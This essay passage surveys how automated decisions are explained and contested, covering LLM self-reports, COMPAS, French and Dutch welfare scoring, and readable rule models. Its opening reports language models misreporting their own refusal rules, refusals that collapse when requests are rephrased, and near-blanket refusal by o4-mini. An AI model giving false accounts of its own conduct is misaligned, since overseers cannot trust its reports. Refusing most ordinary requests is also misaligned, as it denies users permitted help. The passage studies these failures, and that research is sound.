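DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, stated that it always refuses requests for religious proselytizing, but it wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism as the ultimate path to enlightenment when asked. It broke its stated rule in all ten test requests of this kind. The stated rules also differed between models. All four models gave the same type of rule, such as "always refuse" or "refuse unless certain conditions hold", for only five of the 45 kinds of request.

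The scores do not measure self-knowledge very well, though. Every violation came from a set of requests that the model should have refused under all the stated rules. A model could therefore score highly by refusing nearly everything, and o4-mini refused 94% of these requests in their original wording. Mittal also used DeepSeek-V3.1 to sort the stated rules into types, although it was one of the models being tested. A second model agreed with 87% of its classifications.

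Wording seems to explain many of the violations. When the requests were rephrased or translated, DeepSeek-V3.1's refusals fell from 66% to 14%, and GPT-4.1's from 67% to 23%. A model whose refusals depend this much on wording may have no simple rule to report. In Plunkett and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning had first given the models fairly consistent preferences, which may be partly why their reports were more accurate.

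### A true reason that did not help

When a conventional program decides, its rules are already written down, and a language model only has to explain the result. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, tested how well 20 models do this, using 141,750 explanations and seven rule systems. Three rule systems encode American rules on food assistance, public housing and student aid, and four control access to documents and computer systems. Since the rules run as programs, Arunkumar could calculate exactly which changes would reverse each refusal.

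In one case, a family applying for public housing has net assets above the $100,000 limit and also owns a home it could live in. Either fact alone makes the family ineligible. Given the rules and the application, the language model Gemma-4-12B explained that the family's assets exceeded the limit and cited the correct regulation. This explanation is true but omits the home, so if the family brought its assets below $100,000 and reapplied, it would be refused again.

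The family also loses the chance to correct a mistake. If the record of the home were out of date, they would have good reason to say so, but the explanation leaves out the home.

Arunkumar asks whether changing the facts that an explanation cites, while leaving the request unchanged, could reverse the decision. By the hitting-set duality described earlier, it could only if the cited facts include at least one from every sufficient reason. The family's assets and its home are two sufficient reasons with no fact in common, so citing only one of them is not enough. Ana's refusal is different, because any two of her four sufficient reasons overlap. If her lender gives her any one of them in full, she can get the loan by changing the facts it names.

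In six of the seven systems, when a refusal had several reasons, citing only one in full almost never gave the applicant a way to reverse the refusal. In the seventh, the reasons shared a fact, so citing one was always enough. Anyone can work this out from the rules before a language model writes anything.

### Why checking for correctness fails

Suppose 100 families are refused because of both their assets and a home. Sixty get an explanation that mentions only the assets, and 40 get one that mentions both. All 100 explanations are true, so a check for correctness cannot separate the 40 helpful explanations from the 60 unhelpful ones.

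Arunkumar measured this as the probability that a check rates a helpful explanation higher than an unhelpful one, counting a tie as half, so a coin toss would score 50%. When a refusal had several reasons, checking whether the explanation named a rule that had caused the refusal scored 49%. When a refusal had a single reason, the same check scored 93% on explanations by the smaller models, because the applicant then needs only a true reason.

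Language models used as judges had the same trouble. Three of them rated 84% to 89% of the explanations as correct or nearly correct, but their ratings scored only 56% to 62% at identifying the helpful ones. When Arunkumar asked them whether changing only the cited facts would get the request approved, GPT-6 Luna scored 97%, Gemma-4-31B 92% and Qwen3.8-27B 67%. An agency could therefore use a strong model to check its letters, but it would need some exact calculations to find out which model is strong enough.

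Stronger models wrote more helpful explanations, though refusals with many reasons were hard for all of them.

| Reasons for the refusal | Helpful explanations, 11 smaller open models | Helpful explanations, 5 leading commercial models |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 84% |

"Helpful" is a generous label, because an explanation qualifies if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the refusal, even if it doesn't suggest that change. Arunkumar also asked three smaller models to tell applicants exactly what to change, and applying their advice reversed the refusal in only 17% to 21% of cases.

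Adding one sentence to the instructions, asking the model to name every rule that caused the refusal, raised the share of helpful explanations considerably, from 23% to 84% for Gemma-3-12B. Calculating the reasons first and giving them to the model worked even better, with an average of 95% for the three models tested. The model also needs to be given the rules. Without them, Gemma-4-31B's share of helpful explanations for public housing fell from 100% to 15%.

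The applicants were invented, and every combination of facts counted equally, so these figures do not show how often real families have several reasons against them. Another language model extracted the cited facts from each explanation. Arunkumar checked 200 by hand and agreed with that model on 95% of them.

The remedy conflicts with the American guidance that giving a refused borrower more than four reasons is unlikely to help. Arunkumar notes that when a borrower is refused for five independent reasons, a notice that follows this guidance can leave them unable to reverse the refusal.

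### How much weight each account deserves

When a conventional program decides, a reviewer can check the explanation against the program's rules and, if they agree, accept it as true. Before using it as advice, the reviewer should ask for every sufficient reason for the decision, which the agency can calculate without a language model.

A rule recovered by J-Miner deserves less weight. An auditor could use it to find suspicious patterns across thousands of decisions, such as the use of a variable called "foreign" in a model that screens tenants. A court should not treat it as the reason for a particular refusal, especially if the dispute is about whether the model made a mistake.

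A language model's description of its own criteria is weak evidence of how it decides until someone has tested it. If a lender's model generates a statement that it ignores postcodes, a reviewer can rerun a few hundred applications with only the postcode changed, and rerun some unchanged to see how much the decisions vary anyway. If decisions change more often with new postcodes than in the unchanged reruns, the statement is probably false. Otherwise, the test provides independent evidence for the statement.

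## Can outsiders reconstruct the rules without the operator's help?

Ana cannot change a postcode and rerun an application because she does not have access to the lender's software. Journalists and charities seldom have access either, so they usually work from decisions that other people received, copies of personal files and official documents.

| Kind of access | What it can reveal | What it usually leaves open |
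|---|---|---|
| decisions, with some facts about each case | which facts go with which outcomes | facts that the operator used and the outsider lacks |
| personal data requests | the inputs and score of each person who asks | the weights, and the treatment of people who do not ask |
| official documents | the inputs, the target, sometimes the form of the rule | how much each input counts |
| scoring code, with its fitted numbers | the exact calculation | how many people each part of it affects |
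| the trained model, with data to run it on | the output for any case, real or invented | whether the outputs were right |

Knowing a model's inputs is not enough to reconstruct its rules. France Travail, the French employment agency, is testing a model that selects jobseekers whose search for work officials should check. La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, published an internal document about the model in *France Travail déploie un outil de profilage algorithmique à des fins de contrôle* (2026). The document shows that the model is a decision tree trained on 60,000 past checks, and it lists all 26 variables. But the group does not know the questions in the tree, so it cannot simulate which people the model targets. Clubic's *France Travail veut utiliser l'IA pour profiler des millions de demandeurs d'emploi* reports that the agency found in its own tests that the first version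 targeted people on the lowest incomes more often. The agency says it corrected this, partly by removing a variable for past wages.

### From cases to a rule

Suppose a consumer group wants to reconstruct the rule that Ana's lender uses. It cannot make up applicants and ask for a decision, as the extraction programs did, so it has to rely on real applicants.

1. Collect cases. The group asks applicants for their five facts and their result, and 300 reply. It needs approvals as well as refusals, although people who were refused have more reason to answer.
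2. Propose a form for the rule. Five yes/no facts allow 2³², or about 4.3 billion, different tables of decisions. If the group assumes that the lender adds up points and compares the total with a pass mark, only 94,572 of those tables remain. If the assumption is wrong, the true table is no longer among them.
3. Fit the rule. The group looks for the weights and pass mark that best reproduce the results of 200 of the applicants.
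4. Test it on the other 100. A list of the first 200 applicants and their results would reproduce those results perfectly, but it would be useless for anyone else, and the cases held back expose that kind of failure. If the rule fails and the group tries another form, it needs fresh cases for the next test.
5. State what remains undetermined. This includes combinations of facts that nobody in the sample had, other rules that fit equally well, and any facts the lender may use that the group did not ask about.

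### The COMPAS score and age

COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Its owner, Northpointe, now called equivant, keeps the formula secret. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of scores from Broward County, Florida, along with its data, which other researchers have since used.

In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) found that a formula with two features, age and number of previous convictions, predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, which they described as having 137 features. Their formula might therefore replace COMPAS, but it does not show how COMPAS works, because two equally accurate formulas can disagree about many defendants.

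In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant replied that the risk assessment has only six inputs and that the vast majority of the 137 items concern a person's needs. It also suspected that Dressel and Farid had tested their formula on the data they built it from, which would make the formula look more accurate than it is.

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, tried to recover part of the formula itself. Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives the score for violent reoffending as

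score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × education and work + w₅ × history of noncompliance,

without the values of the weights. The last three terms are subscales, each of which combines the answers to several questions. Rudin and colleagues had most of the answers about violence, some of those about noncompliance and none of the twelve about education and work.

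Rudin and colleagues worked around the missing answers by looking only at the lowest scores at each age. Apart from the two ages, everything in the formula can only raise the score. The lowest score at each age should therefore belong to someone who has no points on the other terms and whose first arrest was for the current offence. These scores show the effect of age alone. If the guide's formula were right, they would fall by the same amount with every year of age. Using 92 such people, the researchers found that the scores did not fall at a constant rate.

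| Age | Fall in the violence score per year of age |
|---|---|
| up to about 22 | 0.205 |
| 22 to 35 | 0.070 |
| 35 to 48 | 0.040 |
| over 48 | 0.026 |

A year therefore counts about five times as much at 20 as at 40. As a check, the researchers subtracted this age effect from everyone's score and tried to predict what was left. Including age hardly improved the predictions, which suggests that the subtraction had removed most of its effect.

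The curve matters because ProPublica had adjusted for age in three broad bands when it concluded that black defendants got higher scores than comparable white defendants. If the black defendants in an under-25 band were all 20 and the white defendants all 23, the fitted curve would put the black defendants' scores 0.44 higher because of age alone. An analysis that treats everyone in the band as the same age would attribute that difference to race.

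After removing the age effect, Rudin and colleagues found that adding race to a linear model reduced its typical error on the general reoffending score only from 0.573 to 0.562. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account. Black and white defendants can still get different average scores, because race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data.

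The reconstruction remains a hypothesis. Criminal history explained surprisingly little of the rest of the scores, and Rudin and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was COMPAS or their own incomplete records. They also found a man with 22 arrests and 40 charges who had the lowest possible violence score. Someone may have entered his record incorrectly, or the formula may rate him as safe. Only people with access to COMPAS can check.

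*Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020) quotes Northpointe's reply that the guide's formula is "clearly informal" and that transformations of the variables are beyond its scope. This comes close to admitting the curve. The company also mentioned that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas the researchers had counted charges, a difference they had not worked out from the data. When they switched to arrests, the link with criminal history became somewhat clearer.

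### Evidence that separates two rules

ProPublica and Rudin and colleagues interpreted largely the same scores differently. This can happen whenever two rules give different results only in cases that nobody has observed, as with the permanent job and the pension earlier. Suppose that everyone over 30 in the consumer group's sample has been at the same address for three years, and nobody younger has. The lender's decision on a 40-year-old who has just moved could show whether its condition is "three years at the same address" or "over 30". If she has exactly two of the other four facts, the lender approves her under the age rule and refuses her under the address rule.

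If no such person turns up, other evidence may be enough. A document listing the lender's inputs would rule out the age version if age is not among them. If the lender gives quotes online, the group can request two that differ only in the age entered. For COMPAS, the best evidence would come from scoring the same questionnaire repeatedly with one answer changed, which requires access to the software.

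An operator may offer a summary that makes its model look better than it is. Outsiders cannot detect this from the summary alone, so they need to test the summary on cases that the operator did not select. Rudin and colleagues needed real scores to discover that the COMPAS guide was incomplete, though the guide may have been a harmless simplification.

### Donated SCHUFA files

People can use their right of access to collect such cases themselves. In 2018 two campaign groups, AlgorithmWatch and the Open Knowledge Foundation Germany, started OpenSCHUFA, which asked people to request their files from the credit bureau SCHUFA and donate copies. Journalists at *Der Spiegel* and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk analysed the files and found that SCHUFA had rated some people as a higher risk although it held no negative information about them. SCHUFA called the campaign misleading.

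The project did not recover the formula, because the files contained scores and stored data but no weights. It also depended on volunteers, and people puzzled by a bad score have more reason to donate their files than people with a good one. Such a skewed sample is no basis for estimating how many Germans have a puzzling score, but it is less of a problem for reconstruction. A fixed formula applies to volunteers and everyone else alike, so if the files contain all the inputs, the skew only leaves gaps in the reconstruction.

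SCHUFA introduced its newer score, which has published points, in 2026. Besides the criteria described earlier, it uses the age of a person's oldest credit card and their recent applications for credit. Because people can recalculate this score, outsiders only have to check the published rule instead of fitting one themselves. A single person whose points do not add up to the reported score would show that something is wrong.

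### The code behind the French family-benefits score

CNAF, the French family-benefits fund, has scored claimants since 2010. Amnesty International's *France* (2024) explains that the score runs from zero to one and is meant to identify people who may be receiving too much money. CNAF calculates more than 13 million scores a month, according to Solidaires' *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF*, a statement by the organisations suing CNAF.

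The results alone were enough to raise suspicion. Clubic cites CNAF's own figures for 2024. People on RSA, the French minimum income, were 13% of claimants but 51% of those selected for checks based on the score, which made them about seven times as likely to be selected as other claimants. Outsiders cannot tell from these figures whether RSA itself raises the score or whether people on RSA share other characteristics that do.

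La Quadrature du Net wanted the code to find out. In Viva Magazine's *La Quadrature du Net dénonce l'algorithme de la CNAF*, the group's legal officer, Bastien Le Querrec, says CNAF refused to release it, arguing that publication would help fraudsters. The commission that reviews such refusals decided in December 2022 that CNAF could withhold the current version but had to release old ones. In 2023 CNAF handed over versions from 2011 and 2014 but blacked out some criteria that were still in use.

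According to a question in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, each variable has a coefficient between −0.81 and +0.89, and the program adds these up and converts the total to a score from zero to one. If it uses the logistic function, as such models usually do, a coefficient of 0.89 multiplies the odds by about 2.4.

When a score is a sum, an outsider can learn a lot about it even with some criteria blacked out. If two households are the same on every hidden criterion, the hidden terms cancel, and the difference between their scores depends only on coefficients the outsider can see. This method can't produce a real household's score, but it can compare invented households that differ in known respects. La Quadrature du Net ran simulations and reported in November 2023 that a household's score rose with each additional sign of hardship.

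Fifteen organisations took the case to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, in October 2024, and ten more joined in January 2026. The Défenseur des droits, an independent rights authority, told the court that "a presumption of indirect discrimination seems established", as Génération-NT's *L'algorithme de la CAF est désormais dans le viseur de 25 organisations* reports. CNAF describes the score as a decision aid that helps it find large and repeated overpayments.

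On 15 January 2026, CNAF published the code of a new model, including its weights. The organisations are challenging a decision that involved the 2018 model. In a February filing, La Quadrature du Net (2026) told the court that it had asked for the 2018 model on 28 January and had not yet received a reply. Similarly, if Ana's lender replaced its model after refusing her, she could read the new rule in full and still not know the one that applied to her.

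With the new code, anyone can check whether receiving RSA raises the score. Clubic's *Oui, la CAF a ouvert son algorithme, mais la transparence s'arrête là* reports that it still does when everything else is equal, and so does receiving the prime d'activité, a benefit for people in low-paid work. CNAF says this is because both benefits depend on income that people declare every quarter, which leads to more errors. La Quadrature du Net objects that CNAF has not released the training data, which outsiders need to check how the coefficients came about.

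Published code can also describe a scoring method that keeps changing. Since 2025 the authorities have filled in some income declarations automatically, and CNAF built a second model for the months since that change. According to ethics committee minutes published by CNAF, the score combines both models until March 2027 in proportion to the time each covers. If each model is weighted by the number of months it covers, the second model covered about ten of the 24 months in January 2026 and will cover all 24 by the end of the transition. A household whose circumstances stay the same could therefore get a different score each month.

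### Rotterdam's model, from the inside

Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam used a learned model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of fraud, and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked each year. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, and the magazine *WIRED* examined the model and published the results in 2023. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues describe the method in *Suspicion Machines Methodology*.

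The reporters sent freedom of information requests to governments across Europe, and after nearly two years only Rotterdam had given them a working model. The city first sent the model's training code, variable list and performance evaluations. Training code contains no fitted weights, so the reporters kept negotiating until they got the model file too. The city refused to release the training data and sent charts of each variable instead, but the source code of the charts' web page contained the real records, without names. Feathers (2023) notes in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that most municipalities are less forthcoming.

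The model takes 315 inputs, including caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. It adds up the results of 500 decision trees with up to nine questions each. Written out, the trees could come to 5,000 if-then rules, each of which raises or lowers the score slightly. Braun and colleagues tested the model by changing its inputs instead of trying to read the rules. They made two copies of the data, set everyone's gender to male in one and female in the other, ran both through the model, and compared the scores. They did the same for the other variables.

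This gave different results from comparing real men with real women. In the original data, women's scores were 0.01 higher on average. When only gender changed, the difference was almost 0.02, so other differences between the men and women had offset part of the effect. Parents were almost 1.7 times as common among high scorers as in the data overall, but changing everyone's data to show one child raised the share of people over the threshold to only 1.09 times its usual level. Someone with access to the scores alone would have underestimated the effect of gender and greatly overestimated the effect of having a child.

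Language had a larger effect. People were about 2.2 times as likely to exceed the threshold with poor Dutch as with good Dutch. Braun and colleagues also changed several variables at once and found that a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to exceed the threshold as a single Dutch man.

Some of the invented people were very unlikely to exist, such as a parent over 60 with a young child. The records also included only 52 people under 27, while a representative set of the same size as the full set would have had about 880, so the model was trained on very few young people. Braun and colleagues also lacked the outcomes of past investigations, so they could show that the model gave women higher scores but not whether it was wrong about women more often.

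The city had written a program to test whether the model selected some groups too often, but never used it. CNAF also confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. In both cases, outsiders ran tests that the operator could have run years earlier and much more easily.

Rotterdam had paused the model in 2021 after government-backed auditors found that people could not tell whether it had flagged them and that some of its data could bias the results, according to an account hosted by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The city accepted the reporters' overall findings, said its own tests had led to similar conclusions, and agreed that the language variables were an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background. But it had retrained the model every year, so the findings strictly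 apply only to the version from 2020 and 2021. The city declined to share details of the replacement it was developing.

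## Would it be better to build the system from rules in the first place?

The reporters who obtained Rotterdam's model still had to experiment on it, because nobody could read its 500 decision trees. A city that ranked people with a short list of rules could publish the list. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who helped reconstruct part of COMPAS, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that organisations making high-stakes decisions should build models people can read, instead of building opaque ones and explaining them afterwards.

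Her argument is strongest for tables of data with meaningful columns, such as Ana's five facts. She reasons that an explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because if it always agreed with the model, people could use the explanation instead. This is true of short summaries of a whole model, but a sufficient reason can be exactly right about Ana's refusal without replacing the model.

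Rudin also points out that longer forms are more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks enter 1% of answers wrongly, about 73% of forms with 130 questions contain at least one error, compared with 3% of forms with three questions. The 73% figure is too high for COMPAS if equivant is right that its risk assessment has only six inputs, but the calculation applies to any long form.

A readable model also makes it easier to take other information into account. A judge who can see that a score leaves out the seriousness of the current charge can consider that separately. A caseworker who can read the lender's rule knows that it does not include illness, and so can allow for Ana's operation without counting it twice.

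### Rule lists, trees and scorecards

A rule list is a series of if-then rules in a fixed order, and the first rule that applies decides the case. A small decision tree decides the case through branching questions. A scorecard gives points for facts about the case and adds them up.

Scorecards can also give probabilities. Rudin prints one that a program called RiskSLIM learned from data, for predicting whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. It has five items. Two or more earlier arrests add a point, as does being 18 to 24 at release, and being 40 or over subtracts one. Totals run from −1 to 4, and the risks printed beside them follow the formula

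risk = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score)).

A score of 1 therefore means a 50% risk of arrest, and a score of 2 means 73.1%. Each point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Newer programs produce shorter scorecards. In *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores*, Georgantas and Richiardi (2026) report competitive accuracy on classification tasks with an average of 60% fewer rules than AutoScore, an existing method.

A lender using a scorecard can read the reasons for a refusal from the points. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) explains that this is harder with boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees, because the effect of one fact can depend on the rest of the applicant's record.

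Even a readable model can give a misleading reason. Suppose a tree for Ana's lender checks income first, then job, missed payments and address. Her path is "income above €2,000, no permanent job, a missed payment, less than three years at the address, so refuse". The income condition is superfluous, because she would be refused with a low income too. *No silver bullet* argues that reasons read directly from trees and lists can contain any number of such conditions. It recommends computing exact reasons for readable models as well, which is fast for trees and lists.

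### How CORELS finds the best list

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, present CORELS, a program that finds a rule list and proves that no better one exists. They ran it on ProPublica's Florida data to predict who would face a new charge within two years. One of its lists reads:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
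2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

In ten tests on people left out of the training data, lists like this one were right 66.5% of the time on average, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS. Both figures are modest, since predicting "no new charge" for everyone would have been right about 54% of the time.

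CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules,

where λ is a penalty for length. Angelino and colleagues set λ at 0.005, so an extra rule had to reduce errors by more than half a percentage point, which meant at least 32 of the 6,217 people in the training data. The search works like this:

1. The program combines 13 yes/no features into 122 candidate conditions with at most two parts each, such as "male and 18 to 20".
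2. It builds lists one rule at a time. Each rule predicts whatever happened to most of the people it decides.
3. For each unfinished list, it works out the lowest total that any longer version could reach. The mistakes already made are permanent, because later rules never apply to those people. The total therefore cannot fall below those mistakes plus the penalty for the rules so far.
4. If that minimum is no better than the best complete list found, the program discards the unfinished list and every list that begins with it.
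5. When no unfinished lists remain, the best list found is the best possible.

Suppose the best list so far has three rules and misclassifies 33% of people, for a total of 0.345. Another list has two rules but already misclassifies 34%, so its total can never fall below 0.35. By dropping it, the program avoids checking nearly 1.7 million five-rule lists that start with those two rules.

CORELS checked 28 million rule lists in about 36 seconds. Without its shortcuts, a program would have needed nine hours to check all 25 billion lists of up to five rules. To prove that longer lists were no better, it would have had to check lists of up to ten rules, which would have taken 21 million years.

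The proof covers only lists made from those 122 conditions, with that penalty and those records. Small changes in the records can change which list is best. In seven of the ten tests, the best list had three rules. In the other three tests, it had a fourth rule for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three earlier offences. A 24-year-old with two earlier offences would get a different prediction depending on which tenth of the data the researchers had left out, which is another case of predictive multiplicity.

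The penalty also prevents exceptions for small groups. No rule in the best list can apply to fewer than 32 of the 6,217 people, however clear the evidence about them. A lender using the same method might never get a rule for borrowers who missed a payment while in hospital.

Building a system from rules also requires a source of candidate conditions. *Tabular Foundation Models Can Learn Association Rules* (2026) uses TabPFN, a large neural network trained in advance to make predictions from tables, to generate them. Anyone can apply the resulting list of rules by hand, but they cannot see why the network did not generate other conditions.

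### Where readability costs accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate. The recidivism data support her. Angelino and colleagues compared methods including random forests (combinations of many trees) and found none significantly more accurate than the others. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition to build an opaque credit model and then explain it. According to Rudin, readable models did just as well on the data as opaque ones, and one that she and her colleagues built won a prize.

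As a general reason, she suggests that many different models usually fit a limited amount of data about equally well, and the larger and more varied this set of models is, the more likely it is to include a simple one. This is plausible but not a proof, since every good model for a given problem could be complicated.

Broader comparisons are less favourable to her. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) uses a 2015 test of 41 methods as its baseline. In that test, combinations of many models beat the alternatives by 3 to 5 points of AUC. If every borrower who repaid is paired with every borrower who defaulted, AUC can be read as the percentage of pairs in which the model rates the one who repaid as safer. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) cites four other studies in which boosted trees or similar models were among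 the best.

*TabArena* (2025), a benchmark for models that use tables, rates them the way chess players are rated. The readable entry was the Explainable Boosting Machine, which adds up a separate curve for each feature and sometimes terms for pairs of features. At its best it reached 1292, against 1569 for a neural network called RealMLP, so the network would be expected to win about 83% of direct comparisons. The ratings count wins regardless of their size. By a measure that includes size, the best method on each dataset would have removed an average of 14.4% of the readable model's error and 6.4% of the network's.

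Other studies found little or no loss of accuracy with readable models. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 bio-pharmaceutical tasks in which opaque models were more accurate, but only by a limited amount, and a study of policy decisions that found no direct trade-off. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network designed to be readable, which matched XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree program, on two datasets and performed slightly worse on another.

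A lender can't easily tell in advance which readable method to use. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 of them on 216 datasets. For yes/no outcomes, no method was consistently best, and a dataset's characteristics did not reliably predict which method would perform best on it. The study did not include opaque models, so it does not show how large the performance gap is between them and readable ones.

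The performance gap between readable and opaque models may also be growing. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) notes that networks like TabPFN often outperform boosted trees, although researchers know little about how these networks reach their predictions. A readable model that matched the best opaque model in 2018 might not match the best one today.

Rudin's best reply is that benchmarks keep the data fixed. In a project to predict electrical failures under New York's streets, the results of different methods differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Because her team could read the models, they were able to correct the data and drop false assumptions, which improved the predictions considerably. A benchmark cannot measure that benefit. But an outside developer who never sees how a lender collects its data may not gain it.

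A less accurate model harms applicants too, because the lender will refuse more people who would have repaid. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* reports a similar argument from medicine, that doctors must use whatever gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque. A lender therefore needs to measure the difference in accuracy before choosing a model. Rudin suggests banning opaque models for certain decisions where an equally accurate readable one exists. Her milder suggestion is to make organisations that introduce opaque models report how accurate readable ones are. That would be easier to enforce, and it would show a regulator what Ana gains in accuracy from a decision she cannot read.

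### Networks that become formulas

A Łukasiewicz network is trained like other neural networks, but in such a way that people can read the result as a logical formula. It uses a logic named after the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz, in which a statement can have any truth value from 0 (false) to 1 (true):

- not x = 1 − x
- x and y = max(0, x + y − 1)
- x or y = min(1, x + y)

Each unit of the network adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, the bias, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (Leandro, 2026) restates the conditions under which a unit is exactly an "and" or an "or". Every weight must be −1, 0 or 1. If p inputs have weight 1 and n have weight −1, the bias must be 1 − p for "and" or n for "or". The formula negates inputs with weight −1 and omits those with weight 0. If every unit meets these conditions, the whole network is exactly a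 formula built from "and", "or" and "not".

Ana's lender shows how strict they are. A unit with five weights of 1 and a bias of −2 reproduces all of the lender's decisions, because it outputs 1 if at least three facts hold and 0 otherwise. But the unit is neither an "and", which would need a bias of −4, nor an "or", which would need a bias of 0. For such units, Leandro's procedure tries to find an equivalent arrangement of smaller units. If it fails, it returns the closest match, which leaves the reviewer with an approximation again.

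Ordinary training produces weights such as 0.83, so Leandro compared three ways of pushing them to whole numbers. He tested each ten times on six datasets and counted only one formula as fully exact. That formula, "not (body shape or jacket colour)", comes from an artificial puzzle called MONK-3 and is right 97.2% of the time. It doesn't specify which shapes or colours it means, although the network received each one as a separate yes/no fact. Average accuracy was much lower, between 60% and 71% for the best method on each dataset.

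Leandro's formula for heart disease is more useful. It predicts disease unless one of two reassuring combinations is sufficiently true:

- low blood pressure, a normal heart trace during exercise, and no narrowed vessels
- a high maximum heart rate, no narrowed vessels, and chest pain that is not of the "asymptomatic" type

The formula uses five of 22 features and was right for 85% of test patients. But in the main comparison, all ten runs of the method that produced it gave every patient the same answer and scored 60%. The formula therefore seems to come from a separate, unusually successful run.

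A doctor would also have to remember that "and" has a special meaning here. If three reassuring signs are each 0.66 true, the combination is completely false, because 3 × 0.66 − 2 is below zero. Someone who read "and" in the everyday sense would probably think the patient was fairly safe.

### Writing the norms around an opaque model

Another option is to keep the opaque model and write down the norms its decisions must follow. Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2020), in *Contestable Black Boxes*, call this set of norms a compliance contract. When someone contests a decision, the organisation checks whether the system complied with the contract in that case.

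Their example is Lufthansa, whose pricing software raised fares by up to 30% after its competitor Air Berlin went bankrupt. The German competition authority investigated and cleared the airline. To write a contract for such software, lawyers and developers would start by listing the laws that apply, including those against abusing a monopoly. They would then turn vague requirements into norms that a computer can check. Aler Tubella and colleagues suggest two:

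- The airline must sell all the seats in a cheaper price tier before it offers a more expensive tier.
- A tier's price range may not differ by more than 30% from its average price on the same route and day in the previous five years.

Developers would write these norms in a formal language, and managers, lawyers and, if possible, customers and regulators would review them. The airline would also have to record prices, sales and the version of the software, since nobody could otherwise check an old decision. It could check every decision automatically, but Aler Tubella and colleagues expect that checking only contested ones would often take fewer resources.

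The important choice is the 30% limit used to define "comparable to previous years' prices". A fare that had matched the five-year average and then rose by 30% would just comply. A passenger who thinks that increase is too large would have to dispute the norm itself, because checking the fare against it would only confirm that the fare complies, so it matters who reviews the contract.

A contract also does not explain why the model made a decision. Suppose Ana's lender promises never to use debts more than five years old and to have a caseworker review every near miss. The lender could follow both norms and still refuse Ana by mistake. If it added enough norms to determine every outcome, it would have a complete set of rules and no longer need the model. Aler Tubella and colleagues expect their approach to work best where the regulation is clear and concerns the system's own behaviour.

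Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer went further in 2021 with Algocate, an interactive tool that generates evidence for and against a decision from stated norms. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) think the idea of using norms and justifications is sound, but object that Algocate is hard to use in practice because it needs a complete logical specification of the decision norms and a ranking of arguments by strength.

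Ana's case suggests why both requirements are hard to meet. One norm might count towards a loan because her income is sufficient, and another might count against it because she missed a payment. Without a ranking, the tool could list both arguments but not decide between them. If nobody had written a norm about illness, her best argument would be missing. An incomplete specification can still be used to catch a clear violation, such as the use of a six-year-old debt, but not to show that a refusal was justified.

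### Unreadable inputs

A readable rule helps little if nobody understands its conditions. "If z is above 1.3, then refuse" is short, but z is a sum of rent, phone history and night-time purchases, and that sum has no everyday meaning. The same problem arises if a bank's scorecard gives 40 points for a good score from an outside bureau. Every line of the scorecard is clear, but most of the decision may depend on a calculation the bank cannot explain.

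Letters and photographs make this worse. If a language model read Ana's letter and recorded "illness: yes", a written rule could take her operation into account. Reviewers could read that rule, but not how the model got from the letter to the recorded fact, and a mistake in that step would decide her case as much as a mistake in the rule would.

Rudin accepts that a short list of pixels explains nothing about a picture, so she describes networks that compare parts of an image with parts of training images. Such a network might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. These similarities actually determine the answer, and so far the networks have been about as accurate as the opaque ones they came from. But the network also learns from training what counts as similar, so a reviewer can see which two heads it matched but not whether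 it matched them by colour, shape or the light in the photograph. Rudin criticises heat maps for a similar fault, because they show which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them.

### Clear rules that are unjust

The CORELS list predicts that a 19-year-old man with no earlier offences will face a new charge, but that a 40-year-old man with three will not. Readers can see this without an expert's help, and many people would object to holding a man's age and sex against him even if the prediction were accurate.

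Other effects are harder to see in the rules. The list does not mention race, and CORELS did not use race even when the researchers included it as a feature. Yet among people who faced no new charge, its lists wrongly predicted a new charge much more often for black defendants than for white ones, as COMPAS did. Angelino and colleagues suggest that this is because black defendants in the data were younger and had longer records, averaging 4.4 crimes compared with 2.6 for white defendants. They say the fairness of a transparent model is easier to debate, which is true, but a reader would need the data as well as the rules to discover this difference in errors.

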